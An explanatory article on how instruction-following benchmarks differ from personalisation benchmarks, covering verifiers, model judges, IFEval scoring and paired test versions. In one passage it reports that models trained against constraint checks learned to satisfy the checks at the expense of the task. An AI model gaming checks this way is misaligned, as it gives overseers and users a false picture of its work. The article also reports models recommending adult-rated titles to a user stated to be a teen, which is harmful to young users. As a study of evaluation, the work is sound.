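# Telling instruction-following tests from personalisation tests when measuring language models

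## What instruction-following and personalisation tests measure

Instruction-following tests measure whether a language model meets the requirements a user writes into a request, such as a word limit. Personalisation tests measure whether the model fits its answer to the particular person asking, whose needs the request may leave out. A failure of either ability can produce an answer that is too long or too technical, but disregarding a written limit is a different fault from failing to infer what the user wanted.

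### The parts of a test

A prompt is the text a model responds to. It contains the user's message, any earlier turns of the conversation, and often a system prompt, which gives the developer's standing instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, for comparing models on equal terms. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In one of its examples, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

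A short program called a verifier can check whether an answer meets some kinds of constraint, for instance by counting its words. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write each verifier as a function that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. When a task has several constraints, they multiply the results, so failing one constraint fails the whole task. A verifier always gives the same answer the same score, but no program can reliably decide whether an answer keeps up the persona of a tour guide.

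For requirements of that sort, testers mostly use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. These judges are convenient but fallible. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them and found that raw agreement with human labels overstated how reliable they all were. On one widely used benchmark, a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time scores about 0.48 after a correction for agreement by chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xu and colleagues also found that swapping one judge for another moved scores by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking of models.

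Tests that run over several turns usually use a simulated user, a language model that plays a person with a hidden profile. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) give the simulated user a complete request and the tested model a vaguer version. The simulated user reveals a missing detail only when the model asks a question that matches it, and deflects irrelevant or repeated questions. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the simulator's place on 165 customer-service tasks. They found that the simulators were more cooperative than real people, which made the tested system succeed more often than it did with people.

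### Stated constraints, user attributes and missing information

An instruction-following test scores whether an answer meets stated constraints, which are requirements written in the prompt as instructions. For example, if a prompt contains the instruction "Write a summary in under 150 words", a verifier counts the words in the answer.

Xu and colleagues define instruction-following as producing a response that satisfies the constraints a user specifies. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) add that the response must still perform the task. Without that requirement, 149 words of gibberish would pass a test that sets a 150-word limit. Goldstein and colleagues found that training models against constraint checks alone often taught them to satisfy the checks at the expense of the task.

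A user attribute is a fact about the person asking, such as age, expertise or diet, that changes which answer is best. A preference is what a user wants from an answer, whether or not they have said so. A personalisation test scores whether an answer fits a particular user's attributes or preferences. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gives the example of a user who has an assistant polish an email that mentions a peanut allergy, then asks it in a later session to recommend a Thai dish. Recommending pad thai with crushed peanuts is a failure, even though the second request doesn't rule it out.

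The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) divides preferences into explicit ones, which users specify directly, and implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour or context. A user can state a preference explicitly without making it a constraint in the request being tested. Feng and colleagues planted each preference in past conversations at three levels of directness. In the most direct version, a user says that pollen brings on hay fever every spring. In the second, the user asks for help with an email that mentions sneezing and a meeting in a tea house instead of the park. In the least direct, the user describes watery eyes on windy days among the blossom but never names an allergy. The later request, for a spring picnic plan, is the same in all three cases and contains no instruction about pollen, so even the most direct version tests personalisation.

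Sometimes the model has neither an instruction nor a user profile to go on. An underspecified request leaves out information needed to tell which answer is best for the user. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) give the example "Is coffee good for you?", where a paragraph praising antioxidants would be a bad answer for someone with certain health conditions. They also give a question about how antibiotics work, where the best answer depends on how much biology the reader knows.

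In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a more formal definition, calling a problem underspecified when the known facts leave more than one possible value for the target. If a player in a guessing game knows only that the animal can swim, it could be a penguin or a dolphin. Similarly, a user's request is underspecified when two people could both have typed it and would need different answers. Malaviya and colleagues count ambiguous wording ("What is a transformer?") as a form of underspecification, while Huang and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem.

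Zhang and colleagues found that over half of 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant lacked critical information, as in "recommend a laptop" with no budget or intended use.

The same requirement can appear in all three situations:

| Situation | The request | What the model has about the user | How the model could know to avoid peanuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following test | "Suggest a Thai dish without peanuts" | Nothing | By reading the instruction |
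| Personalisation test | "Suggest a Thai dish" | An old email that mentions the allergy | By connecting the email with the request |
| Underspecified request | "Suggest a Thai dish" | Nothing | Only by asking |

### Notation

Let *x* be the prompt and *r* a requirement that an answer must meet to suit the user, such as leaving out peanuts or avoiding jargon. Let *h* be the evidence about the user, meaning everything the model receives about them apart from instructions, such as a profile, past documents, earlier conversations or a passing remark. Software often pastes *h* and *x* into one block of text before the model processes it, so the two letters refer to the text's role rather than its location.

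Let *y* be the answer, and let v(*y*, *r*) equal 1 if the answer meets the requirement and 0 if it does not, whether the verdict comes from a verifier, a judge or the user. (Papers differ in their letters; in *ComplexIF*, *r* is the response.) Then:

Instruction following = P( v(*y*, *r*) = 1, given that *x* states *r* )

Personalisation = P( v(*y*, *r*) = 1, given that *h* implies *r* and *x* does not state it )

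Each probability is taken over test items and repeated answers, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Testers estimate it as the fraction of answers that pass, so 40 passes in 50 answers give 0.8. The requirement and the verdict can be identical in the two formulas, but the source from which the model could learn *r* differs.

*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) applies almost exactly this split to assistants that choose among software tools. Some of its test queries name the tool the user wants, so the assistant can choose from the text alone. The others don't name a tool, so the assistant has to infer which one that particular user would want.

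When neither *x* nor *h* contains *r*, the model can ask, guess, or cover several cases in one answer. Asking takes an extra turn, but a good question brings *r* into the conversation. To cover several cases, the model might give a general answer about coffee and add a paragraph for people with high blood pressure. This works when there are few cases, but it makes the answer longer for everyone.

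A model is guessing when it writes its default answer, the one it gives without any information about the user. Suppose that 100 people send the question about antibiotics, that 60 are beginners and 40 are specialists, and that no single level of explanation suits both groups. An answer pitched at beginners then succeeds 60 times and one pitched at specialists 40 times. No model, however capable, can do better than 60 without asking about the user or covering both cases. If a tester happened to draw only beginners, a model that always wrote for beginners would get a perfect score without adapting to anyone. Lucky defaults are frequent enough to matter. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that models met requirements missing from the prompt 41.1% of the time.

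A model can also guess silently or state its guess. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studies deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. It sorts their reactions to missing information into three categories: "unaware", where the agent answers without recognising the gap; "assume", where it states its assumptions; and "ask". "Unaware" was the most frequent category for every agent studied. When an agent states an assumption, the user can at least correct it.

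### Where the two lines of work came from

Instruction-following and personalisation tests both took shape in 2023, in response to different problems. Researchers had already been training models to follow instructions, using worked examples and human feedback, but according to Goldstein and colleagues, IFEval was the first benchmark to measure this ability. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* to address problems with scoring. Human evaluation was slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, model judges might be biased, and there was no clear standard for judging instructions such as "write with a funny tone". IFEval therefore uses only "verifiable instructions", such as "write in more than 400 words", which a simple program can check.

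Later benchmarks added more types of constraint, longer conversations, and open-ended instructions about tone or audience, where responses have to be graded by a model. The leading models now score close to perfect on IFEval. On the harder program-checked tasks in *ComplexIF*, the best of 14 models met every constraint only 48.4% of the time.

In April 2023, seven months before IFEval, Salemi, Mysore and colleagues published *LaMP*, a benchmark built on users' own documents. Research on search engines and recommender systems had dealt with personalisation for years. Salemi and colleagues objected that the standard language benchmarks took a "one-size-fits-all" approach, which left no room for adapting to individual users. One of their tasks is to write a headline for a journalist's article, given that journalist's earlier ones. Formally, the task is to find the most probable output given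 an input *x* and a user *u*, where the model can draw on a profile of *u*'s past texts, which is *h* in the notation above. Later work has extended *h* well beyond documents. *HyperTrace* (2026) lists tests built on long-term conversational memory, changing profiles and interaction histories that span many sessions.

Instruction-following tests were meant to apply a standard that did not depend on who was judging, while personalisation tests were meant to apply one that changed with the user. This affects how they are scored. Anyone can check a word limit without knowing who set it. It is harder to establish whether a text suits its reader, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hold in their survey, *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era*, that only the target user can judge this accurately. They therefore list instruction alignment, personalisation and general quality as separate objectives.

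### One piece of context, two readings

The boundary is less clear in practice than in the formulas. Malaviya and colleagues, who gave evaluators extra context for underspecified requests, noted that one can read such context either as writing instructions or as user attributes. They class the desired length of an answer under the scope of the query and fluency in a language under user attributes. Yet their sample question for fluency is whether the user would like the response in French, and IFEval includes the language of the response among its verifiable instructions.

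Malaviya and colleagues also distinguished context from constraints by their purpose. They added context to complete a request, so that evaluators had something to judge the answer against, whereas an instruction-following test adds a constraint to find out whether the model obeys it. The same words, such as "the reader is a beginner", can serve either purpose, so a tester has to decide which one is intended before interpreting the result.

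Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues warn that unmeasured subtasks can confound a score, giving instruction following as one example. Personalisation tests can have this problem because a model that correctly infers that a user wants short answers must still write a short one. Bean and colleagues advise testing such skills independently and measuring the components of a composite ability separately.

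When a test combines instruction-following and personalisation into one score, a model that obeys every written limit but ignores the information it has about the user can score the same as a model that uses that information but breaks the limits. Someone choosing between the two models could not tell from the score which would serve a given user better, and a developer could not tell which ability to improve.

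## Deciding which ability a test item measures

A tester can usually work out which ability an item measures before running any model on it. Four questions sort most items:

1. Is the requirement in the text the model sees?
2. Does that text give an order, or state a fact about the user?
3. Could a model with no information about the user pass?
4. Would two users who sent the same request deserve different answers?

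### Answering the four questions

Software may add saved settings, a profile or passages from old conversations to the user's message, so a tester should print the model's complete input and look for the requirement there. If the input contains neither the requirement nor any evidence for it, the item measures what a model does when information is missing.

An order such as "use no technical terms" states the requirement, while a fact such as "I am 12 years old" leaves the model to work it out. Some sentences, such as "I'm 12, so keep it simple", do both, and a model could obey the order while ignoring the age. A tester who wants to measure personalisation has to cut "so keep it simple".

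A model should be able to pass an instruction-following item without any user information, but a personalisation item is faulty if a model can pass it that way. The surest check is to run the item in the baseline condition, with the user information removed, but single items can still mislead. *MedGuardBench* (2026) tests guardrail models, which screen for unsafe cases, and some of its medical cases are unsafe only because of the patient's profile. Models that never saw the profile still caught most of those cases, because they flagged indiscriminately and raised false alarms on safe ones. Adding the profile raised accuracy by 12.0 to 20.0 points and cut the false-alarm rate by 12.1 to 39.7 points, although part of that gap may come from how the models without profiles were trained, since their training explanations relied on the missing profiles. An item where the user's details call for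 caution should therefore be paired with one where they don't. Likewise, an item where the user is a child should be paired with one where the user is a pharmacist, to detect a model that writes for children whoever is asking.

The question about two users applies only to the requirement under test. Everyone who writes "under 150 words" should get fewer than 150 words, even if they would enjoy different examples. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator given no information about the user preferred the answer written without a profile in 62.5% of comparisons. When the evaluator saw the user's true profile, this fell to 54.8% for the same answers. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that drop, so a little over half of it came from the match between user and answer. Even with the true profile, the evaluator more often chose the answer written without one, which suggests that many requests don't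 call for a different answer for each user.

The two imagined users should differ in little besides the attribute under test. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) criticises the common practice of swapping one user's history for another's, because the new history changes the subject matter as well as the preferences. If the answer then changes, the tester can't tell which difference caused it. A better pair would be two pupils with the same biology homework, one aged 12 and the other 17.

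### One request in five versions

Suppose that a 12-year-old sends the request "Explain how antibiotics work". The table keeps that request fixed and varies what comes with it.

| Version | What the model also receives | What it measures | A pass shows | A fail shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | "Under 150 words, no technical terms" in the same message | Instruction following | The model kept to two written limits | It ignored a limit or could not keep to it |
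| (b) | The same order as a standing custom instruction | Instruction following | It applied a stored order that the request did not repeat | It lost the order, misapplied it or let another one override it |
| (c) | "I am 12 years old" | Personalisation from a stated fact | It worked out what the age required and did it, provided it fails (e) | It did not connect the age with the explanation, or could not write simply enough |
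| (d) | Earlier chats that imply a 12-year-old | Personalisation from implied evidence | It also recognised the user's age from the chats, provided it fails (e) | It missed the evidence, drew the wrong conclusion or did not act on it |
| (e) | Nothing | The default answer | The default happens to suit a 12-year-old | Nothing about obeying or adapting |

In version (e) a model might also ask who the explanation is for, which calls for a different kind of scoring.

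The word limit applies only to versions (a) and (b). Being 12 doesn't imply a 150-word limit, so a tester who ran the same word-counting verifier on (c) would fail some good answers. Versions (c), (d) and (e) all require an explanation that a 12-year-old can follow. This requirement differs slightly from "no technical terms", because a strict checker might reject "bacteria", a word the child probably knows and certainly needs.

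Running several versions on one model makes a failure easier to trace. A model that passes (a) but fails (c) can write plainly but did not do so after learning the user's age. If it passes (c) but fails (d), it can write for a 12-year-old but missed the signs that it was talking to one. If it passes (e), its passes on (c) and (d) are weak evidence that it adapts to the user, because its default answer would have been good enough.

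Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested 13 models on something close to versions (e), (d) and (c). They wrote 500 questions like those children aged 7 to 11 ask, such as whether it is okay to lie if it makes someone happy. The models were given each question on its own, then with a hint such as a remark about a school friend's drawing, and then without the hint but with a system prompt stating that the user was a child of that age. A model judge scored how well the answers suited a child, on a scale from 1 to 5. The hints raised the average score by 0.887 points over the bare question, and the stated age added a further 0.780. The models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31 on the bare questions, but those low scores don't show a failure to adapt, because nothing in the input indicated that the user was a child.

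The hints were in the same message as the question, which makes them easier to use than the old conversations in version (d). *LUCid* (2026) tests that harder case, where a model has to infer user attributes from past sessions. Gemini, GPT, Claude and Qwen models struggled to use such an attribute even when they received the relevant session directly.

### Stored orders that products call personalisation

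Version (b) is easy to misclassify because of the names companies give their features. *Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) lists four personalisation features in the main chatbots: custom instructions, chat history, preset styles, and personal details such as a name or occupation. A preset style such as "Concise" is an order, an occupation is a fact about the user, and a chat history is mostly evidence for the model to draw inferences from. Custom instructions can hold orders or facts, since people use them both to describe their background and to demand a certain tone. A tester therefore has to sort each sentence by its content, not by the feature's name.

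Clark and colleagues treated custom instructions as orders and audited whether GPT-5 Chat obeyed them. They collected 115 custom instructions posted on Reddit and kept 65, dropping those about role-play, bypassing safety measures and other matters unrelated to seeking information. They gave GPT-5 Chat each instruction as its system prompt, then had GPT-5 Mini hold conversations with it to try to provoke violations and flag any apparent ones.

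It flagged at least one conversation for 84.6% of the instructions, but this greatly overstates how often GPT-5 Chat disobeyed. Two expert annotators both saw a violation in only 22.2% of the flagged conversations, and at least one saw a violation in 48.1%. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.38. Some instructions concerned matters such as how to express uncertainty, where a violation is hard to define.

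The failures that people confirmed often involved complicated instructions. One user wanted short replies to questions in brackets and full replies to all others, but GPT-5 Chat sometimes gave full replies to both. In other cases the auditor contradicted the stored instruction. For example, one user had asked for concise answers, but the auditor then asked for three paragraphs and GPT-5 Chat wrote them. Clark and colleagues leave open whether a standing preference or the latest request should take priority. Testers can't score the three paragraphs as a pass or a fail until they decide this.

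None of these failures involves misunderstanding who the user is, so a low score on version (b) is evidence about how a model stores, applies and ranks instructions, even if the feature is labelled "personalisation" on the settings page.

### Keeping a trait from becoming an instruction

A personalisation test can turn into an instruction-following test by accident. If the only information a model has about a user is "This user is vegan", the sentence works much like an order to leave out meat. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) take strict precautions against this in *AgentPersonaBench*, a benchmark of 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits. In each task, the model plays a person running an everyday errand.

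Each task starts with a trait and a contrasting value that would lead to a different choice, which is another form of the question about two users. A person with that trait is then picked from a million synthetic profiles, and the whole profile goes into the system prompt, so the trait is one description among hundreds. The errand never mentions the trait or the fact that it is a test. The score depends on what the model does, not on how it describes itself. Programs carry out 78.5% of the checks, and a model judges free-text conversations.

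In one example the trait is a vegan diet and the errand is choosing a meal. The same persona does this in four settings:

- **Survey:** The model answers three questions about food, each offering two plant-based dishes and two with meat, such as chickpea curry and beef lasagne. It passes only if all three choices are vegan. Random choices would pass 12.5% of the time, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.
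- **Chat:** The model asks an assistant for dinner ideas, and the assistant keeps tempting it with animal products ("just one salmon night?"). It has to refuse every time.
- **Web:** The model orders from a mock restaurant website, and a program checks the ingredients of everything in the order.
- **App:** The model places a similar order in a desktop program, which it operates through the screen.

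Before accepting a task, Huang and colleagues ask "can an agent pass this task without conditioning on the assigned persona?" Automated checks search everything the model can see for the name of the trait or a hint of the right answer. The task may include a list of ingredients, but not a label that gives away the answer. The checks also test whether a model could pass by always picking the first option. Human reviewers then look for subtler leaks, such as a note that a person never mentions alcohol, and for wrong options that a model would reject on price alone. They also check that any numerical threshold follows from the trait, which is the same problem as deciding how many words a 12-year-old can handle. Reviewers sent back 1,957 of 3,882 candidate tasks at least once.

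The 12.5% figure assumes random choices. A model that picks vegetable dishes by default would score higher than that without reading the profile, so anyone who copies the design should also run the tasks with the profile removed.

The best of the 20 models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 84.7% of the tasks, and the weakest passed 50.5%. Huang and colleagues also compared six OpenAI models on 140 single-trait scenarios that exist in all four settings. GPT-6 Astra passed 64.3% of these in every setting, and GPT-5.6 Luna only 37.9%. Astra's separate scores were higher, at 85.0% in the survey, 85.7% in chat, 89.3% on the web and 80.0% in the app. Some of the drop is expected, because passing four times is harder than passing once. If Astra's failures in the four settings were independent, it would pass all four only 52% of the time. But of the 119 scenarios Astra passed in the survey, it failed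 17 in the app, so a questionnaire can't replace a test of what a model does.

Models sometimes fail even when they can use the software. In one task, the persona was sceptical of social media and the model had to choose apps for a new device. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 completed the steps but picked photo-sharing and public feed apps.

Even so, this tests whether a model can act as a person, not whether it can serve one. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls the first role-playing and keeps "personalisation" for a model that adapts to a user's persona. The two require nearly the same response to a vegan's dinner order, but different responses to the antibiotics request. Huang and colleagues count it as an error when a model playing a primary-school pupil solves formal algebra. By the same standard, a model playing a 12-year-old should be hazy about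 antibiotics, whereas a model answering a 12-year-old should know exactly how they work and explain it in words the child understands. The 84.7% therefore can't be read as a score for version (c) or (d), though a tester writing those versions can use the same precautions.

### Is personalisation a kind of instruction following?

Researchers disagree about how separate the two abilities are. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, which tests whether models respect preferences from earlier in a conversation, and calls this "another dimension of instruction following". *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealPref, which uses long simulated histories. It criticises many earlier tests, including PrefEval, for relying on short contexts and a single preference, "resembling instruction-following instead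 of genuine personalization". Huang and colleagues, by contrast, write that instruction following "differs fundamentally" from acting on a trait that the task never mentions.

Version (c), where the user writes "I am 12 years old", best supports the position of Zhao and colleagues. People usually mention their age in a request because they want the answer to take it into account, so one can read the sentence as a shortened instruction. Guo and colleagues would probably also put this version close to instruction following, since the age is a single fact right beside the request.

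But models don't reliably treat such a fact as an order. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026) added the statement "user is a teen" to 118 requests and used a model to judge whether each answer was suitable. Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsuitable answers to the 43 requests that touched on subjects such as alcohol or sex. On the other 75, which were harmless-looking requests for films and series, 80% of its answers were unsuitable, and it often recommended titles rated R or TV-MA. All six models did worse on the harmless-looking requests, with gaps of 14.7 to 80.0 percentage points.

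Misra and colleagues then inserted a word such as "explicit" or "naughty" into the film requests. Qwen's rate of unsuitable answers fell by as much as 57.3 points, largely because it refused more often, while Gemini 3 Flash gave far more unsuitable answers than before. The new word changes what the user is asking for, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The experiment also didn't compare facts about the user with direct instructions, so it can't show how much better an instruction would have worked. It does show that a model given the user's age can apply it to one request and ignore it in the next.

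Version (d), where earlier chats imply the age, fits the view of Zhao and colleagues less well. They say their test requires a model to infer a preference, retrieve it from a long conversation, follow it, and know when to do all this unprompted. Of these steps, only following the preference resembles obeying an instruction, and the model can't do that until it has worked out what the instruction would be. They also found that a one-sentence reminder to consider earlier preferences raised scores, which suggests that models were often able to follow a preference but did not do so without being reminded.

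Guo and colleagues would count version (d) as much closer to genuine personalisation. They fairly object that short contexts are unrealistic, but the length of a conversation doesn't separate the two abilities. An instruction to avoid technical terms is still an instruction after 300 turns about other things, and "I am 12 years old" requires the model to make an inference even in a one-line conversation.

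Huang and colleagues' position is strongest on version (d), because nothing in the earlier chats tells the model how to write, and weaker on version (c), where the user states the relevant fact outright. Their own system prompt also assigns a persona, which could be read as a blanket order to behave like that person. They reply that "A persona is not an operational command". That reading would also make all personalisation count as instruction following, since every assistant has a general order to be helpful, and the term would no longer help anyone find out what went wrong.

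Some evidence also suggests that the two can conflict. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) scores role-appropriate behaviour with a rubric and written constraints with IFEval-style programs. Giving models a persona made them less reliable at meeting the constraints, though the drop was larger for some types of constraint than for others. The models were again acting as someone, so this is only indirect evidence about serving a user.

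Test builders can classify an item by whether anyone has written down the specific requirement. Nobody has in versions (c) and (d), so both belong with personalisation. Zhao and colleagues are right that in both, the model must still finish by writing to a requirement, so following Bean and colleagues' advice to test component skills separately means running version (a) as well.

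## Testing whether a model obeys stated writing instructions

Version (a) of the antibiotics request, with its two written limits, is an instruction-following test with one item. A useful test needs hundreds of items, because a model can keep to a word limit and still be unable to avoid commas. For each item, the tester chooses a task, adds constraints that an answer can meet all at once, writes a verifier for each constraint, and scores the answers.

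IFEval, a 2023 benchmark that several later ones extend, has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each. The constraints come in 25 types, such as writing a set number of paragraphs, avoiding listed words, answering entirely in capital letters, or ending with an exact phrase.

### Building the items

The task should not have its own requirements for the form of the answer, because these could clash with the ones the tester adds. For ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues took requests from existing datasets, had a model remove every requirement about the output, and dropped any request that had nothing left. Another approach is to keep the constraints people actually write. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a test based on in-house requests to a corporate assistant. A model extracted the constraints from each request, and each verifier, the program that checks a constraint,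 had to pass independent test cases. About 33% of the requests remained, giving 1,000 prompts and about 1,800 verifiers. Many of the constraints concerned the fields of structured data. The test is realistic for that workplace but covers only requests that a program can check.

Constraints drawn at random often contradict each other. Zhou and colleagues, who built IFEval, give the example of a prompt that sets a limit of five paragraphs but also requires fewer than 20 words. They attached one to three random constraints to each task, then used a model to find illogical prompts and removed them. They had a model rephrase the rest, since a tested model might otherwise do well by recognising one fixed wording, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand. Xu and colleagues added an automatic check that each task is possible. They give a strong model up to eight attempts and keep the task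 only if at least one meets every constraint.

This filter favours tasks that suit the model doing the filtering. In the part of ComplexIF that uses judges, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks, its answers determined which ones were kept, and it was one of the three judges. It also came first, which might have happened anyway, but a tester can avoid the doubt by filtering with a model that isn't in the comparison.

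A constraint should also require something that the model would not do by default. One of IFEval's published examples is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink. The answer must include the name, location and year, and has a limit of 487 words. A full answer takes about a dozen words, so a model would pass even if it ignored the limit. To find such items, a tester can run every task without its constraints and count how often the answers pass anyway. The baseline condition in a personalisation test serves the same purpose.

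A test can overstate how well a model follows instructions if it includes instructions that match what the model would do anyway. *Harness-IF* (2026) measures how well coding agents obey rules, and separates out the rules that go against each agent's default behaviour. All 12 models did worse on those rules than on the whole set, by 5.81 points on average. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) contains only instructions that go against trained habits, such as writing code without comments or giving deliberately wrong answers. GPT-4.1 scored 50.33 out of 100 on it and OpenAI's o3 scored 76.52.

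The verifiers need testing too. The instruction in a prompt may be "around 450 words" while the program still checks for at least 400. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such mismatches by giving a model both the prompt and the verifier's code. The model caught 898 of 900 prompts with planted errors in a trial. It also found some flawed or ambiguous prompts in IFEval itself, which the researchers corrected.

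Another common mistake is to run the verifier on the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer, as well as on the answer itself. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes an evaluation suite whose default settings apply IFEval's checks to both. A model told to avoid commas could then fail because of a comma in its reasoning, which the user never sees. Scores from those settings are not comparable with scores for the final answer alone.

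### Scoring one prompt in four ways

IFEval counts passes both per instruction and per prompt, and applies its verifiers both strictly and loosely, which gives four scores.

Per-instruction accuracy is the share of all constraints that the answers meet. Per-prompt accuracy is the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint. Under strict scoring, the verifier checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Under loose scoring, it checks eight versions of the answer and counts a pass if any version passes. These are the unedited answer and the seven versions made by applying three edits, alone and in every combination: removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, deleting the first line, and deleting the last line.

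Suppose the prompt is "Write an invitation to an office picnic in under 60 words. Mention sunscreen. End with the exact phrase: See you on Saturday." Two models each write 45 words and mention sunscreen. One ends with the right phrase in bold, so asterisks surround it. The other ends with "Hope you can come." A strict verifier marks each answer as meeting two of the three constraints.

| Measure | Right phrase, in bold | Wrong phrase |
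|---|---|---|
| Strict, per instruction | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Strict, per prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Loose, per instruction | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Loose, per prompt | 1 | 0 |

Loose scoring gives the more sensible result here, since few people would call the bold phrase a failure. But it can pass answers that break a rule. If a 62-word invitation has the first line "Sure, here is a short invitation", deleting that line leaves 56 words, which is under the limit. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one.

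Suppose the benchmark has a second prompt with only one constraint. If the model meets that constraint and two of the three on the picnic prompt, its strict accuracy is 3/4 per instruction but only 1/2 per prompt. Per-instruction accuracy pools all the constraints, so a prompt with three counts three times as much as a prompt with one.

A model's IFEval score depends on the measure. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it scored 76.9% per prompt and 83.6% per instruction under strict scoring, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose scoring. An unlabelled "IFEval score" could be any of these four figures.

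Per-prompt accuracy also depends heavily on how many constraints each prompt has. On ComplexIF's program-checked tasks, the average model passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The share of individual constraints that models met stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%, so each constraint remained about as hard, but a model had more chances to miss one. In conversations of four to ten user turns, models met constraints from the opening message as often as those from the last one, so forgetting did not explain the failures.

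### What the verifiers miss

A verifier checks only its own constraint. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) cites an IFEval prompt for a story from a man's perspective, with some conversation and no more than two uses of the letter "i". The program only counts the letter "i", so an answer consisting of just the letter "a" would pass.

A program that prints "AAA" in response to every prompt scored 17.55 on IFEval, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. "AAA" satisfies instructions to avoid commas, leave out forbidden words, write entirely in capitals or stay under a word limit.

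The result matters most for low scores. GPT-2's 19.72 is little evidence that it can follow instructions, because printing "AAA" every time also scores well above zero. A model that scores 95 can't have done so by printing "AAA", since many of IFEval's constraints demand a minimum length or particular words, but it could still write poor stories and get the same score. Running a constant answer through a new test takes minutes, and its score belongs next to those of the real models.

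The tester has to score the content to measure whether the model also did the task. Goldstein and colleagues do this in LIFT-Bench, where models draft documents from an outline. Most of the score comes from constraints on individual sections, including what each must discuss, and a judge checks those content requirements. A response that meets every formatting constraint but isn't a meaningful document scores close to zero.

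### Constraints that need a model judge

FollowBench and ComplexBench, both from 2024, extend instruction-following tests to requirements that no program can check. FollowBench covers five types of constraint, which *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) lists as content, situation, style, format and example. Each FollowBench sequence starts with a plain request and adds one constraint per level. One begins with a question about what Milton Friedman saw as the responsibility of business. Later levels add the effect on society's ethics, a consequence for community relations, a case study, and an expert opinion or statistic. The judge receives the whole sequence, must identify what each level added, and answers yes or no for each addition. The levels show how many requirements a model can meet before it starts to miss some, and nearly all models do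 worse as the number rises.

ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions with about four constraints each, some of them conditional. In one example, the model must answer questions about ancient Chinese classics in at least 500 characters, but reply to questions about any other book with a fixed sentence saying that it is still learning. The user then asks about four classic novels. The first scoring question is whether the model recognised which case applied, and the other scoring questions depend on that one. A program checks the length, and a judge decides, for example, whether the reply is logically consistent.

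Relying on a judge makes the scores less stable. Zhou and Shbita report that the same judge's scores for the same ComplexBench answers can vary by up to 2% with different random seeds. Switching between the English and Chinese versions of the benchmark changes scores by 2% to 4%. Replacing the judge can have a larger effect, as it did on ComplexIF, where scores shifted by 5 to 9 points. Those shifts were systematic, with GPT-5.5 the strictest of Xu and colleagues' three judges for 13 of the 14 models and Claude Opus 4.6 the most lenient for 12. Two judges agreed on 94% to 96% of individual requirements, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.53 to 0.64, because about 90% of requirements passed under any judge.

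A gap of three points between two models therefore means little if different judges scored them. Testers can limit the problem by using the same judges for every model, averaging the scores of several judges, and using programs for every check that a program can do.

Long texts leave room for many more constraints, which makes conflicts between them harder to avoid. Pham, Sun and Iyyer dealt with this in Suri (2024), a dataset for long-form writing, by collecting 20,000 long texts written by people and having a model write an instruction with multiple constraints to fit each one. If the model describes the text correctly, the constraints must be compatible, because a text that meets them already exists.

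LIFT-Bench instead generates the constraints first, with up to 80 in a task. Its software doesn't check constraints of different types against each other. In the example Goldstein and colleagues print, one section must be in German and must also contain the English word "tournament" three times, which is possible but odd.

Their results show that the number of constraints predicts difficulty poorly. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when each constraint applied to a named section, but only 0.71 when the constraints applied to the whole document, even though those tasks had far fewer constraints. The judge made errors here too, scoring 0.73 out of 1 against human annotations on F1, which counts both false alarms and misses.

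### IFBench and unfamiliar constraints

By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that models had learned IFEval's 25 types of constraint rather than the general skill of following instructions. Developers had good reason to train on similar material, and at least one public training set follows IFEval's format.

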